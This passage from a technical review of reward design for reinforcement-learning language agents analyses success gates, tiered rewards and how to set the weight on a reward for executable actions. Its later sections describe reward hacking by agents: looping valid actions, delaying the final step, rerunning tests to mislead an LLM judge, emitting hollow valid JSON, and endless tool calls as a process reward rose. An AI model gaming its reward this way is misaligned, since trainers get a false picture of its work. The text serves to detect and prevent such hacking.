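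Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, reverse the condition. Their agent plans a series of searches to answer a question, and its reward is

R = R_ans + [R_ans = 0] × R_aux

R_ans measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. R_aux rewards the right format and reasoning that follows the plan, but it counts only if the answer has no overlap. Qian and colleagues added this condition to avoid disturbing what the model learns from answers that are partly or fully correct.

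For the mug rollouts, take 0.1 times the executability rate as the additional reward:

| Rollout | Paid after success | Advantage | Paid after failure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 1.089 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Wandering | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.52 |
| Repeated failures | 0 | −0.58 | 0.038 | −0.63 |

The success gate prevents the agent from earning reward by wandering, whatever the weight. It can also help with the main task when the additional reward is much easier to earn than the task reward. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for keeping its responses short. Under GDPO, giving this reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

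But the success gate gives nothing to either failed rollout, although one of them contains 31 of the 32 rejected commands across the three rollouts. If no rollout in the group succeeds, as often happens early in training, there is no signal at all. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, warns that too strict a gate recreates the problem of starting without any reward. It recommends supervised training first, partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Its own gate worked because it depended on a partial-credit score that was above zero in a meaningful share of the rollouts.

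A gate can also open before full success. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained agents to repair software. The outcome reward is −2 if the agent submits nothing, −1 for an empty patch, 0 for a patch that fails the tests and 10 for one that passes. Rewards for individual steps, such as 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, count only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold of 0. As they describe it, any non-empty patch opens the gate, even one that fails the tests. However, their printed formula keeps the gate closed when the outcome reward equals the threshold, so if a trainer copied it literally, only a passing patch would open it.

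In the mug task, the gate could open once the agent has picked up the mug. The run with repeated failures would then earn some reward for its 19 executable actions, and the wandering run, which never found the mug, would earn none.

The reverse gate provides a signal in the rollouts where the success gate provides none. It does not discourage the rejected command in the quick success, but that is only one of the 32. When every rollout fails, however, the reverse gate favors wandering, as an ungated grounding reward does.

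It can also give a worse result a higher reward. Suppose one WebShop agent buys a poor match that scores 0.05, and another buys a product that scores 0 after issuing only valid clicks and searches. With the additional reward above, the second agent receives 0.1 and the first only 0.05. The trainer can prevent this by keeping the additional reward below the smallest positive outcome. The problem does not arise in ALFWorld, where the outcome is always 0 or 1.

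### Tiered rewards

Instead of adding signals, a trainer can list the possible results in order and assign a value to each. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, do this for agents that search the web and run code:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct structure throughout | 1 |
| Correct answer, faulty structure | 0.8 |
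| Wrong answer, correct structure throughout | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, faulty structure, but a readable final answer | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Any correct answer outranks any wrong one. Deng and colleagues used these values in all their experiments without tuning them, so there is no evidence that 0.2 works better than, say, 0.05.

A trainer could adapt the tiers to executability by replacing "correct structure" with "every action executable" and dropping the tier for a readable answer. The quick success then earns 0.8, the wandering rollout 0.2 and the repeated failures 0, with advantages of 1.12, −0.32 and −0.80. These rewards put the rollouts in the right order, and the trainer doesn't have to calculate step limits. However, the rule treats one rejected action the same as 31, so rejections after the first don't lower the agent's reward unless the trainer adds tiers for the number of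 failures.

Text-to-SQL offers the plainest examples, because a query can execute and still return the wrong data. Jian and colleagues give 1 for a correct result, 0.2 for a query that executes but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that does not execute. *Beyond Static Pipelines* (2026) adds two rewards instead, +1 or −1 for whether the query executes and +1.5 or −1.5 for whether its result is correct. Leaving aside its smaller terms for format and speed, the sums also form three tiers:

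| Query | Jian and colleagues | *Beyond Static Pipelines* |
|---|---|---|
| Does not execute | 0 | −2.5 |
| Executes, wrong result | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Correct result | 1 | 2.5 |

Both schemes rank the outcomes in the same order, but the different gaps between rewards create different incentives. Suppose the agent can write a trivial query that always executes and is always wrong, or attempt a real one that is correct with probability p and fails to execute with probability f. Before normalization, the real query earns more on average under the first scheme if 0.8p > 0.2f, meaning p is more than a quarter of f. Under the second scheme, it earns more if 3p > 2f, meaning p is more than two thirds of f. If the real query has a 20% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of failing to execute, the first scheme favors attempting it and the second favors the trivial query.

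*Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) uses finer tiers. It penalizes syntax errors and gives a small positive reward to any query that executes. A partly correct result adds credit in proportion to how much of the answer it contains, and a fully correct result adds much more. Partial credit rewards the agent for going beyond the trivial query before it can answer whole questions. By contrast, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 rewards only correct results. According to *Reward Blindness*, the model's developers avoided additional rewards because of unstable training.

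Tiers guarantee the order of rollouts only within a group. If one rollout wanders and two have rejected actions, their rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the wandering rollout an advantage of 1.15. A successful rollout gets the same advantage when the other two in its group score 0. The gap between 0.2 and 1 affects the advantages only when both kinds of rollout occur in the same group.

Trainers can use several of these designs together. Jian and colleagues reward the query in tiers, reward the list of tables only if the final query is correct, and normalize the two rewards separately. They also add 0.1 to the query reward if the whole rollout follows the required format and contains no execution errors. A rollout without errors that ends in a wrong result earns 0.3, while one that recovers from a failed query and ends with the correct result earns 1. Only the extra 0.1 discourages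 earlier failed queries, and the agent loses all of it at the first error.

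## Setting the balancing weight

In the mixed reward r_t = αc_t + βg_t, only the ratio β/α affects how rollouts rank, because multiplying both constants by ten multiplies every total by ten and leaves their order unchanged. If the ratio is too small, training does little to reduce rejected commands, and if it is too large, stalling yields more reward than finishing the task.

Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so two executable actions that make no progress on the task earn the same reward as completing it.

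### When stalling earns more than success

Wang and colleagues do not calculate what these values imply for an agent that stalls, but the totals follow from their settings. In their ALFWorld data, tasks take 8 turns on average and 20 at most. Suppose an agent finishes in 8 executable steps and its progress scores add up to 1. Without discounting, it earns

1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5

If it walks between two counters for 20 steps instead, it makes no progress, but every action is executable and it earns

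20 × 0.5 = 10

Stalling therefore earns twice as much as success. In general, with a limit of L steps and a success that takes n executable steps, success earns more only if α + βn > βL, which means

β/α < 1/(L − n)

Here the bound is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the ratio Wang and colleagues used is six times as large. Their other two datasets give similar results, taking the average number of turns as n and the maximum as L:

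| Dataset | n | L | Success earns | Stalling earns | Bound on β/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3.6 | 9 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| ALFWorld | 8.0 | 20 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.083 |
| VirtualHome | 11.5 | 20 | 6.75 | 10.0 | 0.12 |

The maximum of 20 may describe the dataset rather than limit the agent's own runs, since Wang and colleagues also report ALFWorld results for runs of 25 to 29 steps. With a 50-step limit, the bound falls to 1/42, or about 0.024, as in the previous section.

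Rewarding partial progress also tightens the bound. If the estimator gives a failed run a total of 0.3 for picking up the mug, success earns only 0.7 more than failure, and the ALFWorld bound drops from 0.083 to 0.058.

Discounting loosens it, because the extra bonuses from stalling come late. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of β at each of 8 steps is worth 6.73β at the start of the episode, and at each of 20 steps it is worth 12.83β. If the progress is spread evenly over the 8 steps, it is worth 0.84α. Success then earns more than stalling if

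β/α < 0.84 / (12.83 − 6.73) ≈ 0.14

The bound is 0.11 if the estimator assigns all the progress to the last step and 0.16 if it assigns it all to the first. At Wang and colleagues' ratio of 0.5, stalling still scores higher, at 6.4 against 4.2.

### Finishing late

A ratio below the bound makes success better than never finishing, but the agent can also do most of the task, stall, and finish just before the limit. Without discounting, an agent that delivers the mug at step 20 earns 1 + 10 = 11 under Wang and colleagues' values, more than either of the agents above. Any positive β favors finishing late, because the agent collects the same progress reward and more bonuses.

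With discounting, the agent has to weigh one more bonus against a delay in its final reward. Let c be the share of the progress that comes with the last action. Finishing now earns αc + β. Waiting one step earns β now and γ(αc + β) afterwards. Finishing now is better only if

β/α < c(1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.95 and c = 1/8, the bound is about 0.007, one twentieth of the bound for stalling. Even if all the progress comes with the last action, the bound is only 0.053. At a ratio of 0.05, an agent would prefer success to stalling, but it would earn about 1.44 by delaying its last useful action until step 20, compared with 1.18 by finishing at step 8.

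The agent might drop the mug or misjudge the limit while waiting, so these figures overstate the incentive to wait. Still, it is hard to find a bonus large enough to teach the agent anything but small enough that it still finishes promptly. Penalizing rejected actions instead avoids this problem.

### Why SPA-RL could improve anyway

Despite these incentives, Wang and colleagues' agent completed 79.1% of ALFWorld tasks in new rooms, up from 73.1% before reinforcement learning. Their description of the training suggests some reasons why stalling did not become the agent's main behavior, though they did not test any of them.

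The agent started from three epochs of supervised training on expert runs, so it already finished most tasks and had little practice at stalling. Reinforcement learning then lasted only one epoch and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model's weights fixed. Training that stops early enough can leave an agent far from the behavior that earns the most reward.

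The agent may also have had few chances to discover that longer runs earn more reward. In the paper, the progress estimator scores rollouts that the base agent has already collected. The code repository, *SPA-RL-Agent* (WangHanLinHenry, 2025), lists the same order: collect rollouts, train the estimator, score the rollouts, organize the scored data for reinforcement learning, and run PPO. If PPO learned only from those stored rollouts, the agent could not try new ways of stalling and be rewarded for them. However, the paper's objective averages over rollouts from the current agent, and the repository's instructions do not specify whether the PPO script generates new ones. Even with only stored rollouts, some incentive to stall would remain, because the base agent's failures presumably include long runs with many executable actions.

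A high success rate also does not rule out an effect on run length, since an agent that finishes late still counts as successful. Wang and colleagues grouped completed tasks by the number of steps taken and found that their agent completed fewer tasks than ordinary PPO in 0 to 4 steps and 25% more in 25 to 29 steps. They attribute the gain to better credit assignment in long tasks and the loss to short tasks that need no exploration. A bonus for every executable step could produce the same pattern by lengthening some successful runs. Comparing run lengths on tasks that both agents completed would help to separate these explanations.

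### A bonus that pays only for length

In WebShop, Wang and colleagues' agents received a list of available actions at each step and consistently had an executability rate of 100%. When every action is executable, the bonus depends only on the rollout's length, as it does under masking.

If β was 0.5 there as well, one extra click earned as much as raising the purchase's score from 0.5 to 1. An agent that bought a perfect match at step 4 would earn 3, while one that browsed for 9 steps without buying anything would earn 4.5. No positive weight is useful in this situation, so β should be zero.

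### When changing β has no effect

The bounds above compare total rewards. GRPO trains on advantages instead, and in some groups its advantages do not depend on β at all.

Suppose four rollouts of the mug task all fail at the 50-step limit, with 10, 12, 14 and 16 executable actions. Their rewards are 10β, 12β, 14β and 16β. The average is 13β and the standard deviation is about 2.24β, so the first rollout's advantage is

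(10β − 13β) / 2.24β ≈ −1.34

and β cancels. The other three advantages are −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A trainer who cuts β from 0.5 to 0.001 gets the same update. (With the sample standard deviation, which the previous section used, the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, and β still cancels.) Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so β starts to matter again only when the differences in reward are about as small as that constant.

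The weight does matter when outcomes differ within the group. Suppose that the rollout with 10 executable actions succeeds on its last step and earns an extra α = 1:

| Executable actions | All fail, any β | First succeeds, β = 0.01 | First succeeds, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.34 | 1.73 | −0.90 |
| 12 | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.90 |
| 14 | 0.45 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.34 | −0.53 | 1.51 |

At β = 0.01, training reinforces only the success, but at β = 0.5 it discourages the success and reinforces two of the failures. A small weight therefore protects the task reward in mixed groups but does nothing in groups where every rollout fails, which make up most groups early in training on a hard task.

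The same cancellation occurs when every rollout succeeds. If four successful rollouts take 8, 9, 10 and 11 executable steps, the bonus gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training favors the longest one equally strongly however small β is. In groups of eight rollouts, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed on all eight in about two thirds of groups. A per-step bonus could therefore keep lengthening the runs of an agent that has already learned the task.

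*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives an equivalent result for models that learn without correct answers. The model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own responses, plus a small auxiliary reward. The auxiliary coefficient approximately cancels when all the responses agree, but generally does not when they disagree. The paper caps the auxiliary reward so that a response outside the majority can never score higher than one inside it. It notes that this cap does not directly limit how much the auxiliary reward can change the advantages.

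How the software forms its groups matters as well. In the implementation that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes, each step is a separate sample with its own reward, and GRPO computes the average and standard deviation over all the steps in a group. Four rollouts of 50 steps give a pool of 200. If every rollout fails and the only other reward is a penalty for rejected actions, a rejected step has an advantage of

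−√((1 − q)/q)

where q is the share of steps that the environment rejected. The size of the penalty does not appear. If one step in ten is rejected, each rejected step has an advantage of −3. If only one of the 200 is rejected, its advantage is about −14. The penalty on each rejected action therefore becomes harsher as rejections become rarer, which few trainers would choose deliberately. In the paper's own experiments, a small prediction reward produced advantages of 5 to 9 in size.

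### Designs in which the weight still matters

The most direct change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. With β = 0.01, the four failures above would then have advantages between −0.03 and 0.03, while a success in a group with three failures would have an advantage of about 0.75 from the task reward. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* tested its method with and without the division on a 7-billion-parameter model. In ALFWorld, the success rate was 90.8% with the division and 90.2% without it. In WebShop, it was 72.8% with the division and 75.2% without it. These differences are within the variation between runs, so removing the division did no visible harm.

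*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, because the division also magnifies noise. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact. The executability check is exact, but it gives noisy evidence of task progress, since a failed rollout with 16 executable actions may be no closer to success than one with 14.

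Removing the division can also hurt training. Without it, Liu and colleagues' model never learned the required output format, so a trainer who removes it will probably need to choose β again.

Normalizing the two rewards separately also preserves the weight, as long as no later step rescales the advantages. With a weight of λ = 0.1 on the grounding advantage, the four failures have advantages between −0.13 and 0.13. PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so β doesn't cancel that way. If the trainer standardizes PPO's advantages over the whole batch, β cancels only when the grounding reward accounts for nearly all the variation in that batch.

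Giving the bonus only after success removes it from groups in which every rollout fails, but the problem remains in groups in which every rollout succeeds. Skipping both kinds of group would solve the problem, but it would also discard the only information about executability available early in training.

The weight also keeps its effect if the additional signal never enters the reward. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained an agent to predict the next observation while it learned to act. They added the prediction error to the training loss and weighted it by

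1 − (average return of the group) / (highest possible return)

A group that earns 2 out of 10 on average has a weight of 0.8, and one that always succeeds has a weight of zero. With this rule, the agent completed 77.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.5% for a fixed weight of 1 and 70.0% without the prediction loss, so most of the gain came from adding the loss. Applying the same rule to β inside a GRPO reward would have no effect in groups where every rollout fails, because the division would cancel the weight.

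### Published weights

Most published weights are for penalties on invalid actions rather than bonuses. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per invalid action, as did Lu and colleagues and two earlier studies. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same penalty but a success reward of 1, so its penalty is ten times as large relative to the success reward.

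The last column shows the total if every action up to the step limit incurred the penalty, as a multiple of the success reward:

| Setting | Success | Per invalid action | Ratio | Step limit | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, common values | 10 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qi and colleagues | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| WebShop, common values | 10 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
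| WebShop, Qi and colleagues | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Question answering with search, Qi and colleagues | 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |

A successful ALFWorld run always outscores a failed one under the common values, even if the environment rejects 49 of its actions. With Qi and colleagues' values, however, a success with more than ten invalid actions scores below a failure with none, which could discourage an agent from persisting after early mistakes.

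Their agent still completed 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the larger ratio did not prevent it from learning. Perhaps few actions incurred the penalty. If only unreadable output counts as invalid, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, an agent can soon learn to avoid it. Normalization may also explain the result. Qi and colleagues normalize rewards within groups, so the ratio would have made no difference in groups where every rollout failed.

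Dupty and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of weights, for their penalty on observations that repeat an earlier one:

| Penalty, relative to the success reward | Largest total over 50 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | about 5 | destabilized training |
| 1/40 | about 1.25 | clear, consistent improvement |
| 1/100 | about 0.5 | matched the baseline |

The useful value, 1/40, was within a factor of four of both the harmful value, 1/10, and the value that had no effect, 1/100. A trainer who tried only 1/10 and 1/100 would have concluded that the penalty does not work. Dupty and colleagues describe the outcomes but give no scores for the two rejected values, so it is unclear how large the differences were or where between 1/40 and 1/10 the penalty becomes harmful.

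These fractions do not carry over directly to a grounding reward, because the total penalty depends on how often the penalized event occurs as well as on the size of each penalty. Repeated observations are often more common than rejected actions, since an executable action such as walking back to a counter can also repeat an observation. In Dupty and colleagues' rollouts after 25 training steps, about 30 observations per episode were repeats. At 1/40 of the success reward each, the penalties in an average episode came to about three quarters of that reward. At 1/10, they would have come to three times the reward. If the environment rejected only five actions per episode, penalties of 1/10 each would total half the success reward.

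Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the weights of two other training terms. One encourages the agent to use the task goal and its history, and the other keeps it from doing so in a degenerate way. With both weights at zero, their WebShop agent had an average score of 83.1 and a success rate of 65.0%. At 0.005, these rose to 86.7 and 73.9%. The agent still beat the baseline at 0.01 and 0.02, but at 0.04, eight times the best weight, its score fell to 82.7. That drop below the baseline is too small to mean much on its own, but the gain had clearly disappeared. Their main experiments used 0.01, twice the best value in this test.

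### A procedure for choosing and adjusting the weight

The following procedure combines these bounds with published findings. No study has tested it as a whole. The example uses ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps and a success reward of 1.

1. **Measure the starting agent.** Run it on training tasks and record its success rate, the length of its successful runs, and how many actions the environment rejects per run. If it rejects almost none, set β to zero and stop here.

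2. **Choose between a bonus and a penalty.** A penalty is the safer default unless the agent can easily quit. If it can, compare the expected penalties from a serious attempt with the cost of giving up.

3. **Calculate an upper bound.** For a bonus, use α/(L − n), where n is the length of a quick success. With n = 8, this gives 1/42, or about 0.024. Subtract any progress reward that a stalling agent could still collect from α first. For a penalty, find the largest number of rejected actions, k, in a run that should still outscore a failure with no rejections. The penalty should be below α/k, so if k is 20, it should be below 0.05.

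4. **Check the expected total.** Multiply the weight by the number of rejected actions per run. With 15 rejections, a penalty of 0.01 costs 0.15 per run and a penalty of 0.025 costs 0.375. If the total is several times the success reward, as it was in the setting that destabilized Dupty and colleagues' training, start lower.

5. **Find out what the algorithm does with the weight.** Take one group of failed rollouts from the logs, compute the advantages, double β and compute them again. If they don't change, the weight cancels, and the trainer needs one of the designs described above before tuning it. Repeat the test with a group of successes.

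6. **Try several values in short runs.** Include zero, and space the others by a factor of two to three, such as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. Steps of ten are too coarse, given how close the useful and harmful values were in Dupty and colleagues' experiments. Use more than one random seed if possible, since the differences between weights can be smaller than those between runs.

7. **Adjust according to several measurements together.** A rising total reward is not enough, because the grounding term is part of it.

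| What happens in training | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections stay as frequent as with β = 0 | the weight is too small or cancels | repeat step 5, then double the weight |
| Rejections fall and success rises | the weight is useful | keep it |
| Rejections fall, but successful runs get longer | the bonus pays for length | switch to a penalty |
| Rejections fall, but success stays flat and the agent tries fewer kinds of action | the agent avoids risky attempts | halve the weight |
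| Success collapses or swings widely | the grounding term dominates the updates | divide the weight by four |
| Rejections almost disappear | the signal has done its work | lower the weight towards zero |

8. **Recalculate after any change to the task.** A new step limit, success reward or discount factor changes the bounds, and a better prompt or a list of actions changes how often the penalty applies. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 steps, for example, cuts the bound on a bonus from 0.083 to 0.024, so a weight that was safe in the shorter runs can make stalling the better choice in the longer ones.

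## Finding and preventing reward hacking by valid actions

An agent hacks its reward when it raises the measured score without doing what the trainer wanted. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the score and the quality of the work typically rise together early in training, before further training pushes the agent towards behavior that scores well for reasons other than quality, especially if that behavior is easier to produce than good work. Grounding rewards are prone to this because executable actions are usually much easier to produce than finished tasks.

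Stalling alone does not prove reward hacking. An agent that has learned nothing better may walk back and forth between two counters even if it earns no reward for it, and lowering β would not help that agent.

### Forms of hacking

The simplest form of this reward hacking is a loop of executable actions. When every executable action earns a bonus, an agent can earn more by looping or by delaying the task's last step than by finishing promptly, as calculated in the previous section. Delay is harder to notice than looping because the success rate stays high.

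Agents that use software tools can make redundant calls. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which rewards intermediate steps as well as results, gives an example from programming. For one of its rewards, a language model judges whether the agent repeatedly tried to fix and retest a program. An agent can mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command several times without fixing anything.

Averaging the grounding reward over a rollout does not stop this kind of padding. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents on multi-step tool use, averages a validity score over all of an agent's calls. Unlike a sum, an average does not grow with length alone, but extra valid calls still raise it when another call has failed. In the mug task, 8 of the 9 actions in the quick success were executable, a rate of 0.89. If the agent had also checked its inventory 11 times, the rate would have been 19 out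 of 20, or 0.95.

An agent can also stay with safe actions such as "look" and stop trying ones that often fail, such as cooling the mug.

If the executability check is shallow, the agent may pass it without a working action. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tool-use tasks designed to reveal such exploits, includes a case where an agent writes just enough valid JSON, a structured text format, to pass a check but leaves out the content. If g_t came from a parser alone, this output would earn β.

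### Warning signs

The clearest sign of this kind of reward hacking is a grounding reward that rises while success on held-out tasks falls. A trainer has to log the two separately to see this, because their sum can rise even as success falls. Logging both the total grounding reward and the executability rate also helps. If the total rises and the rate stays flat, the agent is collecting more bonuses by taking more steps.

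Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes training a search agent with a reward that added two positive terms and three penalties. The positive terms were for the answer's overlap with the correct one and for support from the retrieved passages. The penalties were for the number of calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%.

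Longer episodes are a weaker sign of reward hacking. In the video-editing experiments of Zhao and colleagues, training on the outcome alone lengthened runs on a shot-selection task from 22 turns to 35, but the agent used the extra turns well, and its score rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Longer runs are worrying when success does not rise too, or when more runs hit the step limit.

Each sign has an innocent explanation that a trainer should rule out by reading some of the rollouts:

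| Sign | Possible hacking | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding reward rises, held-out success falls | any form | noise in a small test set |
| Successful runs get longer | delaying the finish | the agent now solves harder tasks |
| Observations repeat | looping | the agent is stuck and earns nothing by it |
| More tool calls, same results | redundant calls | the agent is checking its work |
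| Fewer kinds of action, few failures | staying with safe actions | the agent has learned what works |

### Repetition that the executability rate misses

Dupty and colleagues measured how often agents repeated themselves in ALFWorld. They trained one agent with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation, and another with PPO and their penalty on repeated observations. They counted an action as repetitive if it or the resulting observation had already occurred in the episode. Only 4.08% of the GiGPO agent's actions were invalid, but 45.31% were repetitive. For the agent trained with the penalty, 2.79% were invalid and 11.53% were repetitive.

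A grounding reward would have been 1 at about 96% of the GiGPO agent's steps, even though almost half of them repeated something. The agent earned no bonus for valid actions, so this was not reward hacking, but it shows that an agent can stall often and still have a high executability rate.

The figure of 45% needs caution, however, because the same paper contains a second set of measurements for a re-trained GiGPO agent, and the two sets differ widely:

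| | GiGPO, first set | GiGPO, second set | With penalty, first set | With penalty, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 32.27 | 14.7 | 22.02 | 12.5 |
| Invalid actions | 4.08% | 2.0% | 2.79% | 2.6% |
| Repetition | 45.31% | 16.7% | 11.53% | 8.7% |

The gap in repetition is partly due to the second set counting only repeated observations, not repeated actions. The method of averaging probably matters too. The second set averages the rates of individual episodes, so a failed episode of 50 steps counts no more than a successful one of eight. The re-trained GiGPO agent failed 14 of its 128 episodes, and 72% of the observations in those failures were repeats. The failures alone therefore contain about 500 repeats, out of 1,883 steps across all episodes. Counting every step equally would give a repetition rate of roughly a third instead of 16.7%.

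Neither difference explains why episodes in the first set were about twice as long, and Dupty and colleagues do not discuss this gap. The 45% is therefore best read as the result for one trained agent, not as typical of GiGPO.

In the second set, the GiGPO agent had a slightly higher executability rate than the agent trained with the penalty (98.0% against 97.4%) but completed fewer tasks (89.1% against 95.3%), so a trainer who chose between them by executability would have picked the worse one. The gap in success was wider in rooms that were not in the training data, at 82.8% against 94.5%. In failed episodes, 72% of the GiGPO agent's observations were repeats, compared with 27% for the agent trained with the penalty, which mostly kept searching new places until it ran out of steps.

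### How penalizing repeated observations teaches preconditions

The penalty needs only a set of the observations seen so far in the episode. After each action, a program checks whether the new observation exactly matches the text of one in the set. If it does, the agent loses 1/40 of the success reward. Otherwise, the program adds the observation to the set. The agent gets no bonus for new observations, because a bonus could draw it away from its task.

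In an episode with L observations, the agent receives a penalty for each of the D repeats, and the other L − D observations are distinct. For a given episode length, the agent minimizes the total penalty by making as many distinct observations as possible. If it walks between two counters for 50 steps, the first two observations are new and the other 48 are repeats, so it loses 1.2 times the success reward. The grounding reward would still be 1 at all 50 steps.

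The same rule discourages actions that cannot be executed. Dupty and colleagues assume that every failed action returns the same message and leaves the state unchanged, which is true in ALFWorld. After the first "Nothing happens." in an episode, any further failure repeats that message, so the agent receives a penalty whichever command failed. For example, if the agent tries to cool the mug from the countertop and then tries to open a fridge in another part of the room, it is penalized for the second failure even though the two mistakes are different. The agent can avoid these penalties only by learning which actions work in which situations. Avoiding failed actions doesn't keep it from reaching new states, because those actions change nothing.

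In an environment with specific error messages, each new kind of mistake would produce a new observation, so the agent would not be penalized the first time it made that mistake. In WebShop, an ignored click returns the same page, so the agent is penalized even for its first ignored click.

### The controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Dupty and colleagues compared the two agents whose attempts at the mug task appear in the first section. Apart from the penalty, their training was identical, down to the random seed, so they met the same training games in the same order. After 100 training steps, each agent played 128 episodes in rooms it had seen in training and 128 in new ones:

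| | No penalty, seen rooms | No penalty, new rooms | Penalty, seen rooms | Penalty, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 34.4% | 57.8% | 52.3% |
| Preconditions satisfied | 68.0% | 67.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 61.8% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 64.8% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Further violations per episode, after the first | 9.87 | 10.12 | 4.65 | 5.09 |
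| Next action works after a violation | 47.2% | 50.8% | 59.9% | 64.2% |

The agent trained with the penalty made about half as many repeated violations and recovered from them more often. It also searched more widely, visiting 6.2 different locations per episode in the seen rooms compared with 4.7.

The training records suggest that repetition fell before success rose. The order matters because success shortens episodes, which reduces repetition by itself. Around step 50, both agents completed about 21% of their training tasks, but 66% of observations were repeats without the penalty and 52% with it. The share of steps that returned "Nothing happens." was 44% without the penalty and 31% with it. Training success differed only later, at 42% without the penalty and 49% with it around step 100.

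With the penalty, the agent succeeded in 24 more of the 128 episodes in seen rooms. That difference is too large to be luck in the test episodes, but Dupty and colleagues trained only one agent per setting, so it could still be luck in training. The comparison also lacks an agent that received an ordinary penalty for failed actions. Around step 25, the failure message made up roughly 60% of all repeated observations, so at that stage the penalty fell mostly on failed actions. An ordinary penalty for failed actions might therefore have produced much of the same gain.

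### A process reward that rose while results fell

Zhao and colleagues provide the fullest record of an agent that earned more reward for its individual steps while getting worse at its task. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The model chose, ordered and trimmed shots, then added dialogue, music and transitions in a final stage called Fine Cut. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn three times as 1, 0 or −1, and the average became the process reward. Programs and a different judge produced the outcome score.

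With the weight of the process reward fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising during training, while the outcome reward fell after the 30th of 50 updates. The agent went on calling tools to gather evidence and often never committed to a result. These are averages over four attempts at each of 81 test tasks:

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls | Runs that hit a budget limit |
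|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process weight decayed to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Even the fixed weight helped on Fine Cut, the longest task, but it lowered scores on shorter tasks. On shot selection, for example, the score fell to 0.48, below the untrained model's 0.66.

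Zhao and colleagues compared each turn with the same turn in other rollouts, so extra turns did not automatically earn a bonus. One possible explanation is that the judge's instructions give 1 for new, relevant information and 0 for routine file operations. Suppose that at turn 40 one agent writes its answer to a file while another inspects one more frame. If the judge treats writing the answer as routine, its scores discourage finishing and encourage further inspection. Zhao and colleagues suggest, more generally, that the agent overused habits that had helped it early in training.

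Their remedy was to remove the process reward partway through. The weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then followed

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. It was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30. This gave the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone. Nearly all of the gain came from Fine Cut, since the average over the other three tasks was 0.568 against 0.559. The agent also kept some of its habits. After 20 updates without any process reward, it still made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone.

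These results come from one training run per setting, and the decayed run branched from the fixed one at update 20. Zhao and colleagues also chose the interval after seeing where the fixed run went wrong, so someone training on a new task would not know in advance which interval to use.

This evidence applies to grounding rewards by analogy. A language model's judgments can be wrong in ways that an agent may learn to exploit, while a program that checks executability gives no credit for failed actions. But the judge was stricter than a grounding reward in one way, because its instructions ruled out credit for a command merely because it succeeded. Training still tripled the number of tool calls, and a grounding reward would give credit for every call that ran.

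### What happened when trainers added or removed a gate

A success gate gives the additional reward only to successful rollouts, which removes the incentive to stall in a run that is going to fail. Three sets of experiments compare training with and without a success gate, but none uses a plain grounding reward.

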